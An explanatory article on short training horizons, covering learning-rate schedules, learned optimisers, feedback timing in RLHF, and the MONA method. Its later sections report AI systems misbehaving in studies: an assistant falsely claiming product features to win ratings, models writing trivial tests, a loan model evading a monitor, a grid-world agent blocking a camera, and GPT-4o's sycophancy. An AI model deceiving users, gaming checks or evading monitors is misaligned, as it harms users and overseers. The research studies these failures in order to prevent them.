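The greedy program starts with a rate of about 0.5 and is down to 0.02 by step 100. At that rate, the distance left in the shallow direction shrinks by 0.02% per step, compared with 1% at a rate of 1. By step 200, nearly all of its remaining loss is in the shallow direction. The other program has removed almost all of its loss in that direction, but noise in the steep direction has kept its total loss higher than the greedy program's at every step so far. Comparing the two runs at any point in the first 200 steps would therefore have wrongly favoured the greedy program. A single cut in the other program's rate to 1/2 then lowers its loss from 0.51 to 0.26.

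### When the greedy schedule is best

If curvature and noise are the same in every direction, the greedy schedule is optimal for stochastic gradient descent. All the directions then behave alike, so only the total of their q values matters. With one direction, the best rate for the next step is q/(c(q + σ²)), and after k such steps q becomes

qσ²/(kq + σ²)

This is smaller whenever the starting q is smaller, so lowering the loss now never makes it harder to lower later. It can when the curvature is unequal, because two positions with the same loss may have very different amounts of error left in the directions where progress is slow.

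Without noise, the greedy schedule is also optimal for any curvature if the program chooses *momentum* along with the learning rate. Momentum carries part of the previous move into the next one. Choosing both greedily gives the same moves as conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest loss possible for a gradient-based method at every step.

The proviso about momentum matters because, without noise or momentum, greedy rates in the two-direction example would be about 1.01 and then 50.5, which leave a loss of 0.24 after two steps, while rates of 1 and then 100 would leave none. A greedy choice can therefore be slightly wrong even without noise, but its loss still falls below a millionth within 20 steps. The error is severe only with both noise and unequal curvature, because noise leads the program to cut the rate early and unequal curvature makes that cut harmful.

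### The 2018 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, in which the program set both learning rate and momentum. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 ended with a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule ended at 63.86, worse than the best fixed settings at 42.19. The long-horizon schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to cut it. The researchers had to cap the learning rate because without a cap, the loss grew very large partway through the optimised schedule, which would be unstable in a real network.

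They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The learning rate at step t was

α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β

and they tuned the starting rate α₀ and the decay exponent β over 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned over 20,000. The gap in the share of digits misread was less dramatic, though the network trained on the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

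The formula probably made the gap larger. The exponents for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. An exponent of 100, for example, divides the learning rate by about 7 over the first 100 steps and by about 80 million by step 1,000. The measurement covered only the first 100 steps, so the near-zero rate at step 1,000 came from the formula alone.

Adjusting the learning rate during training did not avoid the problem. In another test, a program looked five steps ahead and re-tuned the learning rate and momentum after every ten steps of training. It soon cut the learning rate to a very small value, whatever the starting rate, and progress became very slow. When the noise was removed by using the same batch for all five lookahead steps, the program instead chose rates so high that training became unstable.

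In early trials, tuning that stopped too soon sometimes left the settings at values that happened to work well. A more thorough search would have made the results worse because it would have fit the wrong objective more closely. More data can make results worse in the late-penalty task for the same reason.

### Lost progress instead of a late penalty

In the five-decision task, the error required an early gain, a larger loss beyond the window and an action that the agent could not undo. Tuning a learning rate has the first two. The gain is the immediate drop in noise, and the loss is the progress that a higher rate would have made in shallow directions. But no single step is irreversible, although the time spent on it cannot be recovered. In the two-direction example, suppose an engineer takes over the greedy run at step 200, raises the rate to 1 for 80 steps and spends the last 20 cutting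 it. The final loss is about 0.11, which is a quarter of what the greedy schedule reaches but eight times what the better schedule reaches when used from the start.

Re-planning worked in the reversible version of the five-decision task because the penalty entered the agent's window while it could still act. That doesn't happen here, because each short window includes a small gain from a low rate and very little of the benefit of a high one, so the program chooses the low rate again. This is closer to endless postponement, in which an agent with a moving window always plans to stop one step later.

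The two cases also differ in how much harm a short horizon can do. A late penalty can leave an agent far worse off than if it had done nothing. In the noisy quadratic model, however, the greedy schedule never raises the expected loss, because a learning rate of zero is always available.

### Full-length estimates from short segments

Wu and colleagues expected that any meta-objective that did not correct for the bias would probably fail on much longer runs. Three years later, Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) introduced one such correction in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. Their method updates the settings after every short segment of a run while still counting their effect on the rest of the run.

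Evolution strategies nudge the settings at random and see whether the loss rises or falls. Suppose a run has two segments, with nudges e₁ and e₂ and losses L₁ and L₂. The ordinary method, applied to one segment at a time, bases its update on

e₁L₁ + e₂L₂

This leaves out the effect of the first nudge on the second segment. The persistent version carries on each nudged run instead of restarting it from a common point, and multiplies each loss by the sum of all the nudges so far:

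e₁L₁ + (e₁ + e₂)L₂

The additional term, e₁L₂, is the delayed effect. On average, this gives the correct direction for a slightly smoothed version of the full-length loss.

Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with runs of 5,000 steps, split into segments of 10 or 100. The ordinary method converged to poor schedules, while the persistent method reached the right region even with 10-step segments. As with n-step returns, computing in short segments does no harm in itself if the objective still includes the later steps.

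The drawback is again variance. In a test on text, the variance of the estimate fell at first as the sequence was cut into more segments, then grew in proportion to the number of segments. In *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) removed this growth by keeping one nudge for the whole run. The persistent method also has a smaller remaining error, because the settings change during a run and later segments start from a network trained with older settings. Small updates to the settings keep this error low.

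### Learned optimisers on longer runs

An unbiased estimate covers only the run length researchers choose, which is often short. This matters most for learned optimisers, in which a small neural network replaces the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Researchers train the network on many practice runs and then use it on new tasks, often for far more steps.

*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) already describes practice runs of random length, with occasional very long ones, to encourage good results on long runs. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimiser trained on 10,000-step runs remained stable for 100,000 steps, but the loss levelled off after the first 10,000.

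Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to train a general-purpose learned optimiser. They avoided truncation by running every practice task to its end and scoring only the final loss. VeLO's step sizes typically rose quickly, dropped, climbed slowly through the middle of training and fell again near the end. Nobody programmed in the late fall, which matches the best schedule in the noisy quadratic model.

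At first, the practice runs lasted at most 20,000 steps, and VeLO did poorly on some longer tasks. Raising the limit to 200,000 steps improved those results dramatically but made VeLO considerably slower to train. The problem then reappeared at the new limit. On a task of predicting crystal properties, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it was worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

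VeLO also depends on a fixed horizon. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that the user has to enter the total number of training steps in advance. When Metz and colleagues split 620 tasks into two consecutive runs, simply carrying on past the planned end was the worst of the methods they compared in 52% of cases.

Some of these failures have a cause other than short-horizon bias. *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned version of VeLO reached an average loss of 0.66 in runs of 250 steps, 3.65 in runs of 1,000 and 1,209 in runs of 2,500. The original VeLO reached 0.53 in runs of 2,500. An optimiser with short-horizon bias would make slow progress, but this one made the network much worse. The optimiser had probably reached situations unlike any in its practice runs, where its updates no longer worked. Longer practice runs help with both problems, but only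 short-horizon bias comes from the objective.

More recent work shows that short practice runs can be enough for part of the job. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser with persistent evolution strategies on practice runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, which took only 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. The resulting optimiser did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW in a 50,000-step run on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. It also remained stable while training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

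Celo2 learns only the direction and relative size of the moves. The user sets the overall learning rate and its schedule. In these tests, the researchers chose the rate that gave the best result at the end of the full run, so the setting most prone to short-horizon bias did not depend on the short runs. Moudgil and colleagues say that an earlier version failed on large tasks because it also learned the schedule from short runs.

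*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser that was trained on only 160 steps and still worked on language tasks of 100,000 steps. The 2018 prediction was therefore too broad. Training over a short horizon can still produce a rule for combining gradients that works on longer tasks, although it remains a poor basis for deciding when to cut the learning rate.

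Even so, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that practice is still too concentrated on the start of training, because every new run begins with an untrained network and repeats early steps that the optimiser already handles well. Their method starts most runs from the point in an earlier run where the loss was lowest, before it levelled off or began to rise. The optimiser also begins by imitating a standard one, such as AdamW, and gradually takes over.

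With a simple learned optimiser, this raised an image model's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. With Celo2, which was already good, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 76.4%. Imitation may account for much of the larger gain. In tests on a small language model, imitation helped substantially on its own, while late starts without it made training unstable. Adding late starts to imitation improved results further, and this improvement grew as training went on, as we would expect if late starts help with long runs in particular.

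### Judging a run before it ends

Language model training offers a close parallel to the two-direction example. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a schedule that keeps the learning rate high for most of training and cuts it rapidly at the end. The loss stays above that of a more gradual schedule for most of the run, then drops sharply and often finishes lower. The paper compares the loss to a river valley, where a high rate moves the network quickly downstream but makes it bounce between the steep banks, and cutting the rate lets it settle by the river. The valley is a conjecture about real networks, but it fits the paper's measurements. The loss dips and rises again between two points from the high-rate phase, as it would between opposite banks, but falls steadily between two points from the final phase.

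This makes the loss partway through a run a poor guide to the final result. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that two optimisers can swap rank as the learning rate falls. They recommend comparing optimisers only at the end of training.

Researchers still use shorter tests to reduce costs. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares a new optimiser with AdamW, chose learning rates using runs of 2,000 updates and then used them for runs of 97,656. The paper acknowledges that the final scores may therefore be below the best possible, but considers the comparison fair because both optimisers used the same rates. It is fair only if the short runs misjudged the best rate by about the same amount for both optimisers. Repeating the full-length comparison at a few higher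 rates would show whether they did.

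## What does a short training horizon do to language models?

A chatbot's horizon is how much of a conversation and its consequences the training reward counts. Developers often train on ratings of single replies, usually given before anyone knows what the user did with the answer. This can teach a model to please people even when doing so harms them. But a short horizon can also keep a model from learning to cheat over several steps, which is why some researchers shorten it.

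### Feedback before and after the outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they prefer. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer may give the conversation the highest rating and discover the mistake only after delivery, when nobody asks for another rating.

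In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of feedback matters. They simulated a shop that offered three products per visit. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask the assistant about a requirement such as 8K resolution. The customer bought one product or none, then judged which of two assistants had given better service. The customer judged either immediately or, in what the researchers call partial hindsight, after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

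The researchers also calculated a true utility for each visit. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67. The table shows averages for Llama-2-7B, a small model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

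| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Utility can't be lower than −1 for any visit, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution. The model trained on later feedback truthfully said that none of them did.

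A study with 200 people gave similar results. Each participant used one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. The initial ratings were almost equal, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating was 2.65 for the first version and 3.71 for the second. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% for the first and 23% for the second. True utility averaged −0.16 with the first version, so its customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

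### An omitted future or a faulty rating?

Liang and colleagues also prove that raters' feedback gets closer to the true utility when they see more of the outcome. The error has the same upper bound given earlier for discounted objectives, so the bound shrinks by a factor of gamma with each further step the raters see. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case in which raters see no further steps.

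But leaving out later rewards only partly explains what happened in the shop. A customer who cared only about the conversation would have no reason to prefer a false claim about the television's resolution to a true one. The false claim earns a high rating because the customer uses it to predict what owning the television will be like. The immediate rating therefore includes an estimate of later rewards, and the assistant can inflate that estimate.

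The simulated outcome works better because it doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. Even when the researchers used the small assistant model itself to simulate outcomes, PPO training reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. The small model made more mistakes as a simulator, but the assistant could not increase its reward by inducing them.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example of a reward that ignores later turns. Its training method normally scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. A simulated user continues the chat for up to w more turns, and the score combines the quality of the final result, a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. When w is 0, the reward covers only the single reply.

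In one example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote code at once, assuming that the user wanted lower-case text with common words removed. The user objected, and the final code was still wrong. The model trained on longer conversations asked about these choices first, and its final code passed every test. A judge that rated single replies preferred the immediate code. Testing the code in each first reply gave both models zero, because one had written faulty code and the other none. When the reward included two or three more turns, the question scored much higher than the code.

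To isolate the effect of the horizon, Wu and colleagues trained models to help write documents, using three single-reply rewards and three multi-turn rewards with windows of w = 1, 2 and 3. Models trained with the multi-turn rewards produced better documents in shorter conversations and received higher ratings for engagement. Widening the window generally helped, and the researchers judged w = 2 the best balance between results and the amount of computation.

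Their best-known figures are weaker evidence about the horizon because they come from a comparison with models that had not had this training at all. In that study of 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

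### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

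A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released it.

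The trial had much the same weakness as the training because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. A measurement with the same short horizon as the reward is unlikely to reveal what the reward leaves out.

This was not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the short horizon. Waiting longer for feedback would help if the user acts on bad advice and later regrets it, because the rating could then reflect the outcome. It would help less if the user never finds out that the praise was undeserved, because the later rating would also be wrong.

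### Credit for milestones

With agents that carry out long tasks, developers can reward an action for helping to reach the next subgoal or for the result of the whole attempt. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, tested both kinds of credit, separately and together. A standard method, GRPO, makes several attempts at a task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit, depending on whether that attempt succeeded. Their method, BEACON, adds credit for reaching milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it. (Yoon and colleagues' N-step correction, described earlier, instead keeps the final reward and changes how an update accounts for later tokens.)

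BEACON splits each attempt into segments that end at milestones. If a milestone is worth 1 point, the action that reaches it gets a reward of 1, the action before it 0.95, the one before that 0.95², and so on. BEACON then calculates the average reward per step in each attempt, averages those figures across all attempts that reached the same milestone, and subtracts the result from each action's reward to get its credit. If one attempt takes two steps to reach the milestone and another takes ten, the average is about 0.89, so the first action gets a credit of 0.06 in the fast attempt and −0.26 in the slow one.

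The table shows success rates for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Credit used in training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Segments only | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| Both | 91.4% | 75.6% |

Segment credit alone did very badly on ALFWorld. It depends on how quickly an attempt reaches a milestone, not on what happens afterwards, so an action that reaches a milestone quickly but ruins the rest of the task gets the same credit as one that leads to success. Wang and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and add that milestones in WebShop predict final success better than those in ALFWorld. They used a single random seed, so the smaller differences on WebShop are less certain than the collapse on ALFWorld.

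Whole-attempt credit also failed to reward partial progress. Late in GRPO training, 39% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and they received no more credit than attempts that had achieved nothing. On the longest ALFWorld tasks, adding segment credit raised success from 53.5% to 92.9%. Short segments therefore help identify which actions were useful, as long as the final result also counts.

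### Shortening the horizon on purpose

The case for a longer horizon assumes that the later rewards reflect what the designer wants. If they don't, a longer horizon gives the model more opportunity for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In a multi-step reward hack, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would earn the reward alone.

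Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for the early action. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. Training scores each action by

immediate reward + overseer's approval

and ignores every reward that comes after it. The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model.

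This resembles a one-step value target, with the overseer's approval in place of the value estimate V. A learner adjusts V to match the rewards it later receives, including any from cheating, whereas the approval is a forecast the overseer makes without seeing what the agent's action leads to. A later successful cheat therefore doesn't raise the score of the step that prepared it.

In the main experiment, a language model had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program and then wrote the program. Another model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the ten tests it passed. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

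Suppose all the tests are correct, and the program would pass 60% of a thorough set or 100% of a trivial one. The total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with the thorough set and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the trivial one. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step credit for this total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA gives that step a reward of 0.1 in both cases.

The results followed this pattern in ten training runs of each method. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that all had the same answer, which a useless program could pass. The model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. In the example, MONA gives no extra credit for thorough tests either. Its success probably depended partly on the model's existing tendency to write varied tests, which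 the training did not discourage.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulated loan-review task. Ordinary training led the model to use applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but training with MONA did not.

They also varied the horizon in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects one going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An intended route of 10 steps would earn 0.90 points, while a hack of 30 steps would earn 1.70.

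With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon could fail to finish the task. A somewhat longer horizon gave the intended behaviour, but an even longer one led to hacking. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but the designer would have to know what hacking looked like to find that horizon by trial and error.

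Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack. In another experiment, which the researchers left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. During ordinary training they tried this but didn't keep it up, and they ended up bidding much as they did under MONA.

### Why the harm and the benefit have the same cause

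A short horizon leaves out every reward and penalty that comes after it. In the five-decision task, it leaves out a real penalty of 20 points. Suppose instead that the late reward comes from a faulty sensor, and the agent can give up 1 point to tamper with it. The sensor then reports a gain of 20 points that doesn't exist.

| Beyond the horizon | Choice with all rewards | Choice with a short horizon | True result |
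|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss of 20 after a gain of 1 | Refuse the gain | Take the gain | 0 versus −19 |
| False gain of 20 after a cost of 1 | Tamper | Leave the sensor alone | −1 versus 0 |

In both cases, the short horizon leaves late rewards out of training. This does harm in Nidadala and Guthi's counterexample, which assumes that the late reward is correct, but helps in MONA, which is meant for tasks where the late reward may be wrong. The two results are therefore compatible, and a designer's choice between a short and a long horizon depends on how far the late rewards can be trusted.

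Many tasks contain both kinds of late reward. A programming agent may leave faults that appear months later, and it may also write some of the tests used to judge its work. A short horizon leaves both effects out of training, so the overseer has to account for the later faults when approving the work.

The overseer's approval can account for later consequences only if the overseer knows about them. In the five-decision task, approval would serve the same purpose as the estimate in a one-step target. The agent would be patient if the overseer's forecast included the penalty, and would make the original mistake if it didn't.

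Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of the next state under the expert's policy. Both results concern performance on the task's own reward, so they apply to the designer's real aim only if the reward matches that aim.

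### Should raters see the outcome?

In RLHS, Liang and colleagues want raters to see what happened before they judge. In MONA, however, Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge without seeing the real results, because approval based on results can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

One test of this had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step, and used the copy's final reward as the approval. The agent then had no reason to cooperate with its later self. But it quickly learned to influence the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned.

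Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest arrangement that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer judges whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is also the most restrictive arrangement, because the agent can't use a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. A less strict overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval in their main experiments this way. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, and using the real final reward is ordinary reinforcement learning.

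The disagreement is largely about what the model can influence. In the simulated shop, the television's resolution was fixed before the conversation began, so the assistant could change the customer's beliefs but not the outcome. Showing the rater the result is therefore a good remedy there. It is a poor remedy in the programming task, because the model wrote the tests that later measured its success and so could manipulate the result.

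The shop example also shows a weakness in MONA. The customer's immediate rating, much like an overseer's approval, is a forecast of how useful the advice will be, and the assistant learned to distort it in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent this. They describe RLHS as a remedy for one-step reward hacking, but argue that better oversight would be a safer remedy for future systems that exceed human ability. In the shop, an overseer with access to the product data could provide that oversight.

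Neither group tested a task where the model could influence both the rater and the outcome. For example, the shopping assistant might also write the checklist that decides whether a purchase was suitable. Immediate ratings would reward false claims, while ratings given after the outcome would reward the assistant for writing an easy checklist. An overseer who could see the product data and judged each step separately might avoid both problems, but only if they recognised a bad checklist before anyone used it.

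### The costs of MONA

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA on 2025 systems and recommended closer monitoring instead.

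MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate, and it is unclear how small that is for a very capable system.

A longer horizon isn't always better, either. In a three-step task from the same paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step agent chooses the better path by luck. A short-sighted agent could also find a reward hack by luck, so MONA removes the incentive to plan one but can't guarantee that none will occur.

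Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection to myopic training in a 2020 essay: training a model on one step at a time doesn't ensure that it thinks only one step ahead. The model may have learned to pursue long-term goals in earlier training, and could keep pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay and accept this point. They claim only that their method doesn't reward such behaviour.

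Ngo also argues that, in a difficult task, an overseer has to predict where each step leads and judge the result. Rewarding the result directly requires much the same judgement, so the same errors can occur. If the overseer wrongly values some final state and approves every step towards it, training reinforces the whole sequence. Judging in advance offers some protection, since the overseer approves a step only if its benefit is apparent at the time, but less if the agent can explain its plans persuasively.

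In practice, the overseer will often be a trained model that makes mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this case in the grid world. In data released with the original work, a neural network trained in the ordinary way hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between two learned classifiers' estimates, one of the chance of intended behaviour and the other of the chance of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

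Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, although MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise it. A stronger test would use approval learned only from intended behaviour and train the agent until it completed the task reliably.

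## How can delayed costs be put back into a short-horizon objective?

A designer who can't train on the whole task can still account for delayed costs. The usual methods are to add an estimate of them at the end of the window, move them into earlier rewards, or restrict the states in which a plan may end. All three require some knowledge of what happens after the window, as does the overseer's approval in MONA.

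### Adding a terminal value

Suppose a planner counts h rewards and then adds a terminal value U for the state it has reached. It scores each plan by

r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^(h−1) r(h − 1) + γ^h U(s(h))

Let V* be the best policy's return from a state. If U equals V*, looking one step ahead is enough to choose the best action, just as a one-step value target is correct when the value estimate is exact.

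Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, prove a limit on the loss when U is wrong. Suppose U is within ε points of V* in every state. The error enters the score multiplied by γ^h. It can make the chosen plan look better than it is by γ^h ε and the best plan look worse by the same amount, so one choice can lose at most 2γ^h ε. The planner faces the same problem again h steps later, when everything counts for γ^h as much, so the total loss is at most

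2γ^h ε(1 + γ^h + γ^(2h) + …) = 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ^h)

The proof assumes that a single policy gives the best score over h steps from every state. If U is wrong, there may be no such policy. But the same argument works for an agent that carries out each plan in full before making the next. For an agent that re-plans after every step, the limit is 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ). The table shows both limits for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

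| Rewards in the window | Limit if the agent completes each plan | Limit if it re-plans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 181 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 73 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 1.3 |

If the terminal value is zero and rewards are at most R, ε can be as large as R/(1 − γ), and the limit for re-planning becomes the one given earlier for a plain moving window.

An agent that looks one step ahead can lose nearly as much as the limit allows. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the agent chooses at each step which of two rows of states to enter next. Each step on the lower row loses 1 point and steps on the upper row lose nothing, so the true values are 0 for the upper row and −1 for the lower. If U is −0.51 for the upper row and −0.49 for the lower, it is off by 0.51 for each row, but the agent chooses the lower row every time and loses 99 points.

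Counting two rewards solves this problem for an agent that re-plans. Each plan still ends with a move to the lower row, but the agent carries out only the first move, which is to the upper row, before re-planning. The table's last column is therefore only a worst case.

Sun and colleagues also tested longer windows on simulated robots, with a value function learned from recordings of an expert policy. On the harder tasks, the recordings covered few of the possible situations, and an agent with a one-step window learned very little. The agent needed a window of about 20% to 30% of the task's length to do well.

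### How wrong can the estimate be?

The five-decision task has no discounting, so both limits divide by zero, but the loss can be calculated directly. Suppose the terminal value counts the remaining quick rewards correctly but puts the penalty at p points instead of 20. If the agent takes the quick action throughout a window of h rewards, it scores h inside the window and the terminal value adds 5 − h − p, for a total of 5 − p. Staying patient scores 0. The quick action therefore scores higher only if p is below 5, so the estimate must miss more than 15 of the 20 points.

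The threshold is the same for every window from one to five rewards, because the real penalty replaces the estimate only when the window includes the sixth reward. If the terminal value also undervalues the patient state, an error of just over 7.5 points in each state's value is enough to reverse the choice.

Discounting by 0.9 raises the threshold for p to about 6.9 points, but it is again the same for all five windows. The limit from Sun and colleagues shrinks as the window grows because it holds ε fixed. Here, ε grows as the end of the window gets closer to the penalty, which cancels the extra discounting.

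A longer window can even make the choice worse. Suppose U is −4 after any quick action and 0 otherwise, so it omits the later quick rewards and most of the penalty.

| Rewards in the window | Score for always quick | Score for always patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | patient |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | patient |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | quick |
| 6 | −15 | 0 | patient |

The two errors in U partly cancel in short windows. A window of five rewards includes all the gains that U leaves out, but not the penalty.

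### Moving later value into earlier rewards

*Potential-based reward shaping* changes the rewards themselves. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces each reward with

r(t) + γΦ(s(t + 1)) − Φ(s(t))

An action that leads to a worse state then loses points immediately. The table shows this for the always-quick policy in the five-decision task, where γ is 1. The always-patient policy earns 0 at every step in all three versions.

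| Rewards for always quick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −20 | −15 |
| Φ is the exact value V* | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| Φ is −20 after any quick action, otherwise 0 | −19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −15 |

With either potential, an agent that looks only one step ahead rejects the first quick action. Over the whole task, each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only Φ for the starting state remains, provided that Φ is zero at the end. This remainder is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how their totals compare. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes the best policy, even if the potentials are arbitrary.

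That guarantee applies to the whole task. Over a window of h rewards, the shaped total is the original total plus the discounted potential of the last state, γ^h Φ(s(h)), minus a constant. Shaping is then the same as adding Φ as a terminal value, so a bad potential can do the same harm as a bad terminal value.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this connection to shorten the horizon early in training and lengthen it later. Their agent starts with a guess, G, at the value of each state, which might come from an engineer or from old recordings. Its one-step target is

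r + γ[(1 − w) × G(next state) + w × V(next state)]

where V is the agent's own estimate and w is between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and the guess. At w = 1 it ignores the guess and learns the original task. Raising w gradually lets the agent correct a bad guess as it gathers experience.

If G is within ε of V* everywhere, an agent that solves the modified task exactly loses at most ε(1 − wγ)²/(1 − γ)² in the original task. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, that is about 35ε. This bound is very loose when w is small. At w = 0 it gives 10,000ε, while the one-step bound from Sun and colleagues limits the loss to 198ε.

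A guess can be useful even if it comes from a poor policy. In a ten-state chain where the best policy always moves right, Cheng and colleagues tried using the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted one as the guess. The random policy earned less than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain in much the same way as the true values. With w at 0.5, the agent found the best policy using the random policy's values but not using the short-sighted policy's.

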